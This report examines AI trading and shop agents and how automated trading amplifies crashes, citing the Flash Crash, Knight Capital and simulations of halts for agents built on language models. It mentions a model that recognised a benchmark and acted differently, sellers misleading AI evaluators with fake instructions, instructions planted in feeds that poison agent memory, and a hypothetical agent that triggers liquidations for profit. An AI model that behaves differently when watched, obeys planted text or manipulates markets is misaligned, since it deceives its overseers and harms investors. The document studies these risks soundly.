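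Some models also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and came twelfth. This weakens Goldstein's argument that AI subjects can't tell an experiment from the real world. It also makes the lack of collusion in September harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a real shop.

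### Shops with real customers

In trials with real shops, people have mostly exploited the agent. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, which put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts and partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. In a later trial in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

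These customers were often trying to see what the agent would do, and had little to lose if it went bankrupt. The trials therefore show that people could exploit the agents of that time, but not how often ordinary shoppers would try to, or whether an agent with real competitors would exploit its customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) listed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people restocked the machines for a fee.

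In a newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses open to the general public, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it spent so little, but it made no sales. A service for printing funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

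Three days is too short to judge a new business, and the rules prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, which removed some obvious ways to make money dishonestly. But the same companies' models had made thousands of dollars in the simulated vending business, where every machine had a supply of customers. Strategies that work in a simulator may fail in a real market simply because nobody visits the website.

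### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens. A price of 46 cents implies a 46% chance, so a contract on the opposite outcome should cost 54 cents. If it costs 51 cents, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Its purchases push the two prices up until they total $1. The program profits by correcting an inconsistency, although both prices can still misstate the event's probability.

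In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had made about $40 million from price inconsistencies within a market or between related markets. The estimate doesn't show how much AI agents earned, because blockchain records identify accounts rather than the software behind them, and a simple bot that adds up prices can find the easiest cases. Whether the traders did some harm depends partly on how much of their profit came from accepting outdated offers just before other traders could update them.

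### Agents that pay other agents

There is even less evidence about trade between agents in live markets. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that let agents make payments. As of early 2026, several were still proposals or had few users. One system already in use, on a platform called Virtuals, lets agents hire one another. People proposing a new standard for such jobs reported that agents on the platform had done more than $3 million of trade with one another without escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Nobody has audited the figure, and the people who reported it were arguing for escrow. The total also doesn't separate payments for useful work from payments between agents with the same owner.

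Escrow could create an exploitative niche. Under the proposed standard, an evaluator, which may itself be an AI agent, decides whether the work is good enough for the seller to be paid. Mao and colleagues note that a compromised evaluator would undermine the arrangement. A dishonest seller might find it easier to mislead the evaluator, perhaps with fake instructions like those in the Magentic market, than to do the work.

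Researchers can't yet measure how common any of these niches are in live trade between agents, because nobody has published the necessary records for a large market of AI agents. Testing whether fast sellers beat better ones would require a record of every offer an agent received, including those it ignored, with arrival times and the quality of what it bought. Aquilina and colleagues needed similar records of failed orders to measure the London races. Researchers would also need to know who owned each agent, since sellers that appear to compete may share an owner.

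## How automated trading turns a disturbance into a crash

An exploitative strategy mostly hurts the people who trade against it and the investors who pay a wider spread. A crash spreads the damage much further, because a falling price makes other traders sell, and their sales lower the price again. The first fall may come from a manipulator, a faulty program or an honest investor with a lot to sell. How far the price then drops depends largely on how other traders react.

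### The arithmetic of a falling price

Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further k%. With k = 0.5, an initial drop of 1% causes a drop of 0.5%, which causes one of 0.25%, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the drops add up to a finite total:

total fall = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)%

| k | Total fall after an initial 1% drop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
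| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 or more | No limit unless new buyers arrive |

Raising k from 0 to 0.5 adds only one percentage point to the fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A market can therefore become much more fragile before anyone notices a difference in ordinary price movements.

Two amounts determine k:

k = value of the sales that a 1% fall triggers / value of the sales needed to lower the price by 1%

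If a 1% fall triggers $60 million of sales, and it takes $100 million of sales to lower the price by 1%, then k is 0.6 and the total fall is 2.5%. If half of the waiting buy orders disappear, $50 million of sales is enough to lower the price by 1%. A 1% fall still triggers $60 million of sales, but k is now 1.2 and the fall has no limit.

The formula is only a rough guide, because k changes during a crash. But it shows why people argue about what causes a crash. A 5% fall could come from a 5% shock with no feedback or a 0.5% shock with k = 0.9, and you can't tell which from the price alone.

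### Where the selling comes from

Some of the sales come from stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Someone who owns a share worth 100 might place a stop order at 95. Once the price reaches 95, a basic stop order sells the share at whatever price is available, which may be much lower.

Borrowing can also force a fund to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million to hold $100 million of shares. A 1% fall costs it $1 million, leaving $19 million of its own money. If its lender lets it hold at most five times its own money, its limit is now $95 million. It holds $99 million of shares, so it must sell $4 million of them or find more cash. The lender's demand for cash is called a margin call. In general, after a 1% fall, a fund that has to keep its holdings at L times its own money sells shares worth (L − 1)%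 of its original holdings.

Firms also set their own risk limits, such as the volatility targets that made Kohli's simulated advisers sell together. The quantitative funds of August 2007 had both debts and risk limits.

A market maker can hold only so much of an asset before it has to stop buying. When market makers withdraw, fewer buyers remain to absorb forced sales, so each sale moves the price further.

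The speed of selling affects who can step in to buy, although it isn't in the formula. If each round of selling takes a day, a pension fund has time to notice that shares are cheap and buy some, but if each round takes a second, only other programs can buy.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The four incidents below are analogies for economies of AI agents. None is known to have involved traders that had learned their own strategies.

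The best-documented crash of this kind, the Flash Crash of 2010, began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash later that year. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. A separate paper with the same title, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), adds timings from the full order book.

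| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 p.m. | Prices had fallen all day, volatility was high and liquidity was thinning |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned |
| Next few minutes | High-frequency traders, investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts; arbitrageurs sold shares at the same time, which carried the pressure into the stock market |
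| About 2:42 | A steep fall began, and the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day; the CME's system paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
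| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop |

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers' orders, including stop orders that the falling prices had triggered.

The mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post by Donald Marron, explained that this was dangerous because the program's own sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

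The amplification formula also shows how strong this second loop could have been. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands m times within the minute, and other traders' volume stayed constant. Total volume would then be 1/(1 − 0.09m) times what it would have been without the program. If each buyer kept the contract, m would be 1 and the program would sell only 10% faster because of its own trades. With m = 5, it would sell 82% faster, and above about m = 11, its selling would grow without limit. The program was therefore most dangerous when traders quickly resold the contracts they bought.

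The CME objected to the focus on this order, saying in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. But volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, because the same contract can change hands many times. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders took most of the rest.

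It is less certain what ended the crash. Prices began to recover right after the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the recovery also coincided with a change in the trade reports for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. These reports had been arriving later and later since the crash began, and at about the time prices turned, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labeled as late. Traders may have withdrawn because they didn't trust the data, or the delays may just have been a symptom of frantic trading. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

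### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On 6 May the high-frequency traders accounted for about 29% of the volume, but they never held more than roughly 4,000 contracts.

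In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose and sell when it fell. Market makers did the reverse, which steadies a price. During the crash, this statistical pattern changed for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

The high-frequency traders still did some harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. That would have been less than 2% of the buy orders waiting that morning, but it was almost twice as many as remained by 2:45:28. The same behaviour can be harmless in a deep market and destructive in a thin one. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse, and the later results are compatible with that. The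 data covered only completed trades, so they can't show who withdrew their buy orders.

If the traders had been learning agents, the mutual fund company's program would probably have changed the most. An agent rewarded for selling at good prices would have had a reason to slow down as buyers ran out. But an agent that had learned that steep falls usually continue might have sold faster. The limits on how much traders could hold would have stayed, because they depend on a firm's capital and willingness to take risks. Customers' stop orders would have worked the same way, and arbitrage would still have carried the fall from E-minis to shares.

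A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues suggests that the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on what an asset is worth. AI agents would raise that ratio if they made fast trading cheaper without adding slower investors who are willing to hold the asset.

### Did Navinder Sarao cause it?

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the E-mini market. It alleged that on 6 May 2010 he ran a spoofing program for more than two hours up to the crash, putting close to $200 million worth of downward pressure on the price. It said this contributed to an order imbalance that contributed to the conditions for the crash.

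Sarao pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2016. He also admitted all of the CFTC's allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which explains how the program worked. The program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually starting three or four price steps above the best offer. It moved the orders with the market, typically within half a second, so they stayed visible but rarely traded. Sarao switched it on 3,653 times over about five years. Of its 19,888 orders, only 90 traded even in part. He made at least $9.7 million from it.

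Sarao's program ran for an average of seven minutes at a time, and the E-mini's price fell by an average of just over one step during each run. A step was about 0.025% of the price, so the 5% crash was about 200 steps. For a one-step fall to grow to 200 steps, k would have to be 0.995. Sarao ran the program for much longer than usual on the day of the crash, so its effect may have been larger. But even if his orders lowered the price by ten steps, k would have had to be 0.95, so either the market was already extremely fragile or something else caused most of the fall.

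Aldrich and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They confirmed that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market. On the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the order book were almost unrelated to later price movements. The mutual fund company's sales, in an already unsettled market, were enough to explain the crash. The researchers couldn't rule out that some programs were tracking those distant orders and drove investors away.

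That possibility matters because a spoofer can make a crash worse without starting it. If fake sell orders persuade some buyers to leave, each later sale moves the price further. The CFTC's claim that Sarao contributed to the conditions could therefore be true even if Aldrich and colleagues are right about the cause. When he was sentenced in January 2020, the authorities went further and said his trades had helped start the crash (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). His admission does little to settle the matter, because he knew what he had meant his orders to do but not whether the market would have crashed without them.

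A learning agent could do the part of this scheme that needed a programmer. In February 2009 Sarao asked for a way to vary the size of his orders so that others wouldn't notice the pattern and make his spoofing pointless. An agent rewarded for profit could learn from its own results to vary order sizes. But it would still need victims who trade on the balance of orders in the book, as Byrd's agent did.

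### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

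In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused the on-off signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that signal reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

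Over about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but reaching the limit didn't stop any orders. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

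The errors also gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Even so, the SEC describes no general crash. One likely reason is that Knight was buying some shares while selling others, so its trades didn't push the whole market in one direction. A very large disturbance can remain fairly contained if it doesn't make many other traders sell.

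The initial failure would have been the same with learning agents, because a technician can forget to copy any kind of software. Rewarding the agents for profit might not have helped either. The faulty code had no information about which orders had been completed, and an agent without that information could also have kept trading.

The other traders are more likely to respond differently. Knight's system kept trading the same stocks in the same direction, and a learning agent could discover this pattern and trade ahead of it, which would increase the loss. Repairs could also take longer. Knight's engineers misdiagnosed the problem even though people had written the code, and an agent that had learned its strategy might contain no faulty instruction to find.

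### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

A crash can also happen in reverse, with prices rising suddenly instead of falling. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and came back down within 12 minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. The yield on a ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, ranged over 0.37 percentage points that day, equivalent to a price move of roughly 3%. *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (Treasury & Risk, 2015) reports that larger moves within a day had happened only three times since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

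There was no comparable announcement this time. The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies investigated using non-public data. They found no "clear, single cause", as Proskauer's *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause* reports, but they did find several developments that probably contributed. During one six-minute period, banks made very few offers or none. High-frequency firms often traded with themselves, as both buyer and seller.

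Such trades add to volume without moving any risk to a new owner. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015) notes that volume reached a record that day while liquidity was deteriorating. A program like the one in 2010, which sold more when volume rose, would have sold fastest when the market was least able to absorb its sales.

The formula predicts that when k is close to 1, a disturbance too small to stand out could produce a large move, which would explain the lack of a single cause. But several moderate disturbances at once would look much the same, and nobody has a reliable measure of k for that morning. The case is therefore good evidence that a very large market can lose its liquidity without an obvious reason, but it does little to support any particular explanation.

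Banks would probably still stop quoting in a market they don't understand, because learning agents would give them no new reason to continue. The agents could make the withdrawal more sudden, though, since banks using agents with correlated errors might all judge the market unsafe at the same moment.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers borrow heavily, and they automatically close losing positions. If a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of Bitcoin, a 10% fall in the price wipes out the trader's $1,000. The exchange's software therefore sells the Bitcoin before the price falls that far, which is called a liquidation.

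In October 2025, exchanges liquidated $19.3 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to *AI Trading Agents*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex. Bitcoin fell 14% and rebounded within the hour. A fall of that size wipes out anyone whose position is more than about seven times their own money. Bitfinex calls the episode the largest liquidation in cryptocurrency history, but it gives no source for its figures, so they are less reliable than the official reconstructions of the other incidents.

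Bitfinex says that people still disagree about the causes and that no public evidence links the event specifically to AI agents. Some agents were already trading cryptocurrencies and may have taken part, but nobody has shown that they started the fall or made it worse. Borrowing and automatic liquidation could have caused it without them.

Liquidations also show why k can change so abruptly. Suppose many traders bought at about 100 and put up a tenth of the price as collateral. The exchange's software might do nothing until the price reached 91, then sell all of their positions at almost the same time. k would jump from nearly zero to perhaps more than 1 within a single percentage point of the fall. Someone who estimated k from the first part of the fall would have expected no trouble.

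A learning agent could discover such a threshold and profit from it. In a hypothetical example, an agent has a short position that earns $100 for every $1 the price falls. The price is $92, and liquidations that begin at $91 will carry it down to $86. If the agent loses $200 by selling at bad prices to push the price to $91, its short position gains $600 from the fall to $86, as long as it closes the position before the rebound. This is a small version of the Bank of England's scenario, in which a model learns that stress is profitable. The liquidation software would respond to the price in the same way whether or not an agent caused the fall deliberately.

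AI agents could also start a fall in prices by accident or because someone deceived them. Bitfinex describes security research in which malicious instructions, planted in data feeds or chat channels, entered an agent's stored notes and influenced its trades over several sessions. If many agents read the same feed, one false message could cause the first wave of sales.

### What a market maker could learn from a crash

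Human market makers already withdraw in a crisis. Some of the accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as market makers on 3 to 5 May 2010 didn't trade at all on the day of the crash. Learning could make this more common, and even a single crash could trigger the bias that led the Q-learning investors in Anand and colleagues' fund to withdraw too often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Q-learning market maker can keep quoting when the price falls, or withdraw and earn nothing. In 99 falls out of 100, quoting earns 5. In the other, the market crashes and quoting loses 100. Quoting earns 3.95 on average, so it is better than withdrawing. But if the agent estimates the value of quoting at 5 before a crash, has a learning rate of 0.1 and considers only the present trade, the crash lowers its estimate to 5 + 0.1 × (−100 − 5) = −5.5. It then withdraws whenever the price falls, except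 when it is exploring. It needs eight exploratory quotes that each earn 5 before it starts quoting regularly again. If it explores in one fall out of 20, that takes about 160 falls.

Other market makers would go through the same crash on the same day. If they all learned to withdraw, there would be fewer buyers the next time the price fell, so a fall that would once have been harmless might become a crash.

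A firm could reduce this bias by using a lower learning rate or training its agents on many simulated crashes. If it used simulated crashes, it would have to decide how strong to make the feedback in the simulator. If it chose k = 0.5 and the real market had k = 0.9, a disturbance that caused a 2% fall in the simulator would cause a 10% fall in the real market.

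## Trading halts, delays and kill switches

A trading halt interrupts the loop of falling prices and forced sales, and gives slower buyers time to arrive. Suppose that each 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.9%, so k is 0.9 and an initial drop of 1% grows to 10%. If a pause attracts enough buyers that it takes twice as many sales to lower the price by 1%, k drops to 0.45 and the total fall is only 1.8%. But a fund that has to repay its lender will still have to sell when trading resumes, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it.

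### What trips each control and what it stops

US share markets have controls for the whole market, for single shares and for single firms.

| Control | What trips it | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker, 7% and 13% levels | The S&P 500 index falls that far below its previous close | All US shares and share options, for 15 minutes | Each share reopens on its main exchange, usually with an auction |
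| Market-wide circuit breaker, 20% level | The index falls 20% | The same markets, for the rest of the day | Exchanges open as usual on the next trading day |
| Single-stock price band | A large company's share stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% either side of its five-minute average | That share, for five minutes | An auction on its main exchange |
| Pre-trade limit | An order would take a firm or customer past a preset limit | That order | The firm corrects the order or raises the limit |
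| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program activates it | One trader's or one firm's waiting orders | The firm finds the fault and restarts |

The market-wide circuit breaker is mostly automatic, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A data system reads the index every second from 9:30 a.m. and sends a halt message once the index has fallen far enough. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. on. But the futures exchange CME stops trading by hand. In March 2020 its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and acted about a minute later, and about 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

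A price band immediately blocks trades outside it, and pauses trading in the share only if the price stays at the band's edge. The band moves with the share's average price over the last five minutes.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) summarise the rules for individual firms. The SEC's Market Access Rule makes brokers block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. RTS 6, the EU's standard for algorithmic trading, requires similar checks, plus a kill switch that can cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders.

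A limit is useful only if it can block an order, and Knight Capital's couldn't. A kill switch can cancel orders but can't undo trades. If a firm has sold $50 million of futures and bought only $20 million of the shares it meant to hold against them, using the kill switch leaves it exposed to a price rise on the remaining $30 million.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker tripped only once between its introduction in 1988 and the start of the pandemic. It then tripped four times in ten days, always at the 7% level.

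| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and other market bodies with advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. After each halt, volatility fell to about the level of other volatile days that spring. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Shares then hit the top of their price bands more often than the bottom, which suggests that buyers had returned.

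This is weak evidence that the halts caused the fall in volatility. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening bell, when prices are usually most volatile, so volatility would probably have fallen anyway. On those three days the index also closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

Other research on the same halts is mildly favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that they made prices more volatile and widened spreads just after reopening, but also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry body, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

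The halts also exposed a mismatch between the futures and stock markets. Before three of them, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the most CME then allowed. Anyone who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait for the stock market to open, which may have concentrated selling at the open. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%, and it now reopens these futures five minutes before shares so that traders have a price to go by. Exchanges also agreed, in a 2022 rule filing with the SEC, to analyse and report on any future market-wide halt.

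Single-stock pauses had caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds, although the market-wide breaker never tripped. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers work out what such a fund is worth from the prices of its shares, and a paused share has no current price, so pausing one share can make the funds that hold it harder to trade.

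A circuit breaker can also be set too loosely to trigger when it is needed. On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell by 9.2%, just short of the breaker's first level of 10%. IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. The exchanges then tightened the levels.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

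China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, the index fell 5%, and within seven minutes of the market reopening the fall had reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the trading session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

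Something similar had happened in the United States in 1997, when the Dow fell by 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the index took 24 minutes to reach the next trigger, a 550-point fall, and the market closed early.

The 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang) explains how an approaching market closure can push prices down even if nobody panics. In its model, investors are either optimistic or pessimistic, and the optimists usually borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell if the price falls. They can't sell once it closes, and a large enough fall would cost them more than they own. They therefore have to stop borrowing before the closure, and the price has to drop until the pessimists are willing to hold the shares.

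Suppose optimists think a share is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 90. In an open market, the price is roughly the average of the two valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists have 80% of the wealth, the price is 98, and the closure alone pushes it down to 90. If the two groups are equally wealthy, it drops only from 95 to 90. The breaker therefore does the most damage when pessimists have little money, because they have little influence on the price until the closure makes their valuation the price.

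Optimists who understand this sell before the breaker trips, and they sell more as the trigger gets closer, which is called the magnet effect. Suppose an index is 1% above the trigger and typically moves by 0.5% in an hour. If its movements are random, it has about a 5% chance of reaching the trigger within the hour. If fear of the halt doubles the typical movement to 1%, the chance rises to about 32%.

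The model probably overstates the effect of a short halt, because its market stays closed until the end of the trading period. It also leaves out panics and missing information, the main problems a halt could solve, so it is better suited to measuring a breaker's harms than its benefits. The breaker in the model still made very large daily price swings less likely, though it made prices more volatile within the day. According to an abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading spreads risk among them and how much is irrational speculation.

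### Do traders really rush to sell?

The published paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also tests the theory on real trades. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used S&P 500 futures to measure how far the market was from the nearest trigger from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the trigger, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger, as the theory predicts. However, markets usually become more volatile during a large fall whether or not a breaker is near, so it is hard to tell how much of this the breaker caused.

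Studies of actual halts disagree about whether traders rush to trade before a halt. WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, which it regards as evidence against a magnet effect. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, and traders behaved more alike, but trading volume fell in most cases. A faster fall in prices on lower volume looks more like buyers staying away than sellers rushing to get out, though either could trigger the halt sooner.

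The case for halts is strongest when people sell mainly because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run and call circuit breakers the standard regulatory tool against it. A pause gives investors time to find out whether anything is wrong. It helps much less when prices are falling because of bad news that everyone already knows. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and Chen told Vereckey that the market showed "no obvious signs" of dysfunction as it approached the trigger and would probably have been fine without the halts.

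Chen also argues that a trigger should be wide relative to the market's normal volatility. A 5% trigger is only two ordinary days' movement away in a market that typically moves 2.5% a day, whereas a 7% trigger is seven days' movement away in a market that typically moves 1%. Chen adds that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

### The controls that published trading agents lack

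Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without first waiting for the model to respond. This matters because the models are slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15, took more than four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest configuration.

None of the seven designs with public code has a stop-loss or position limit that is enforced outside the model. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions can fail if the model misreads the situation or someone plants a false instruction. One paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

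These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order by itself. Anyone who connects one to a broker is also subject to the broker's limits, but those limits apply to each customer separately. If 400 customers each run an agent that sells 300 shares at $100, the orders total $12 million even though each customer sells only $30,000 worth.

### Testing halts on simulated agents

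To find out what the missing controls might cost, Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in a large company. When given an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

The researchers also tried real hoaxes, including a false news agency tweet from 2013. When the tweet mentioned Barack Obama by name, Gemini sold 28% of the time, often explaining that the tweet was a known hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. A model that passes a test on old hoaxes may therefore fall for a new one.

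The researchers then put hundreds of agents that followed these measured responses into a simulated market for a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents based on DeepSeek, after three kinds of shock: a fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares by someone else, and a larger sale that, without any agents, would cause a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

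| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents act only on confirmed headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| An agent stops trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All agents' new orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

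The US pause did not begin in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the price band fell along with the price. For example, suppose a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is $96.80, so the bottom of the band, 5% below that average, is $91.96, and the price never reaches it. If the share had fallen to $92 instantly, it would have hit the bottom of the band, which would still have been at $95.

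The freeze worked much better, partly because it was far more sensitive. It stopped the agents for ten minutes whenever the price fell within one minute by more than three times its normal variation, which was roughly 0.2% under the simulation's settings. This sensitivity also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the DeepSeek agents set off the freeze 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Real share prices are less regular than simulated ones, so a trigger this sensitive might stop agents many times a day.

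The freeze stopped only the AI agents. The price recovered because the other traders kept buying whenever the share was cheap. If agents also did most of the buying, freezing them would remove most of that demand, and the result could be much worse.

The results depended heavily on what an agent does when it reaches its loss limit. The limit in the table makes an agent stop trading and keep its shares. When the researchers instead used a stop-loss, which sells the shares after the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks because each agent's sale pushed the next agents past their own limits. A stop-loss may protect a single investor, but this kind of rule is dangerous when many agents share it.

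Halts could trap investors in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. In this market, at least, the agents' rush to sell harmed their owners more than a halt did.

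How much this matters for real markets depends on scale. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash after the fake headline. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share using the same model's decisions.

### Slowing agents down

A delay is gentler than a halt because every order still goes through eventually. To give people or software time to check an agent's actions, a delay would have to last seconds or minutes, far longer than a stock exchange's speed bump.

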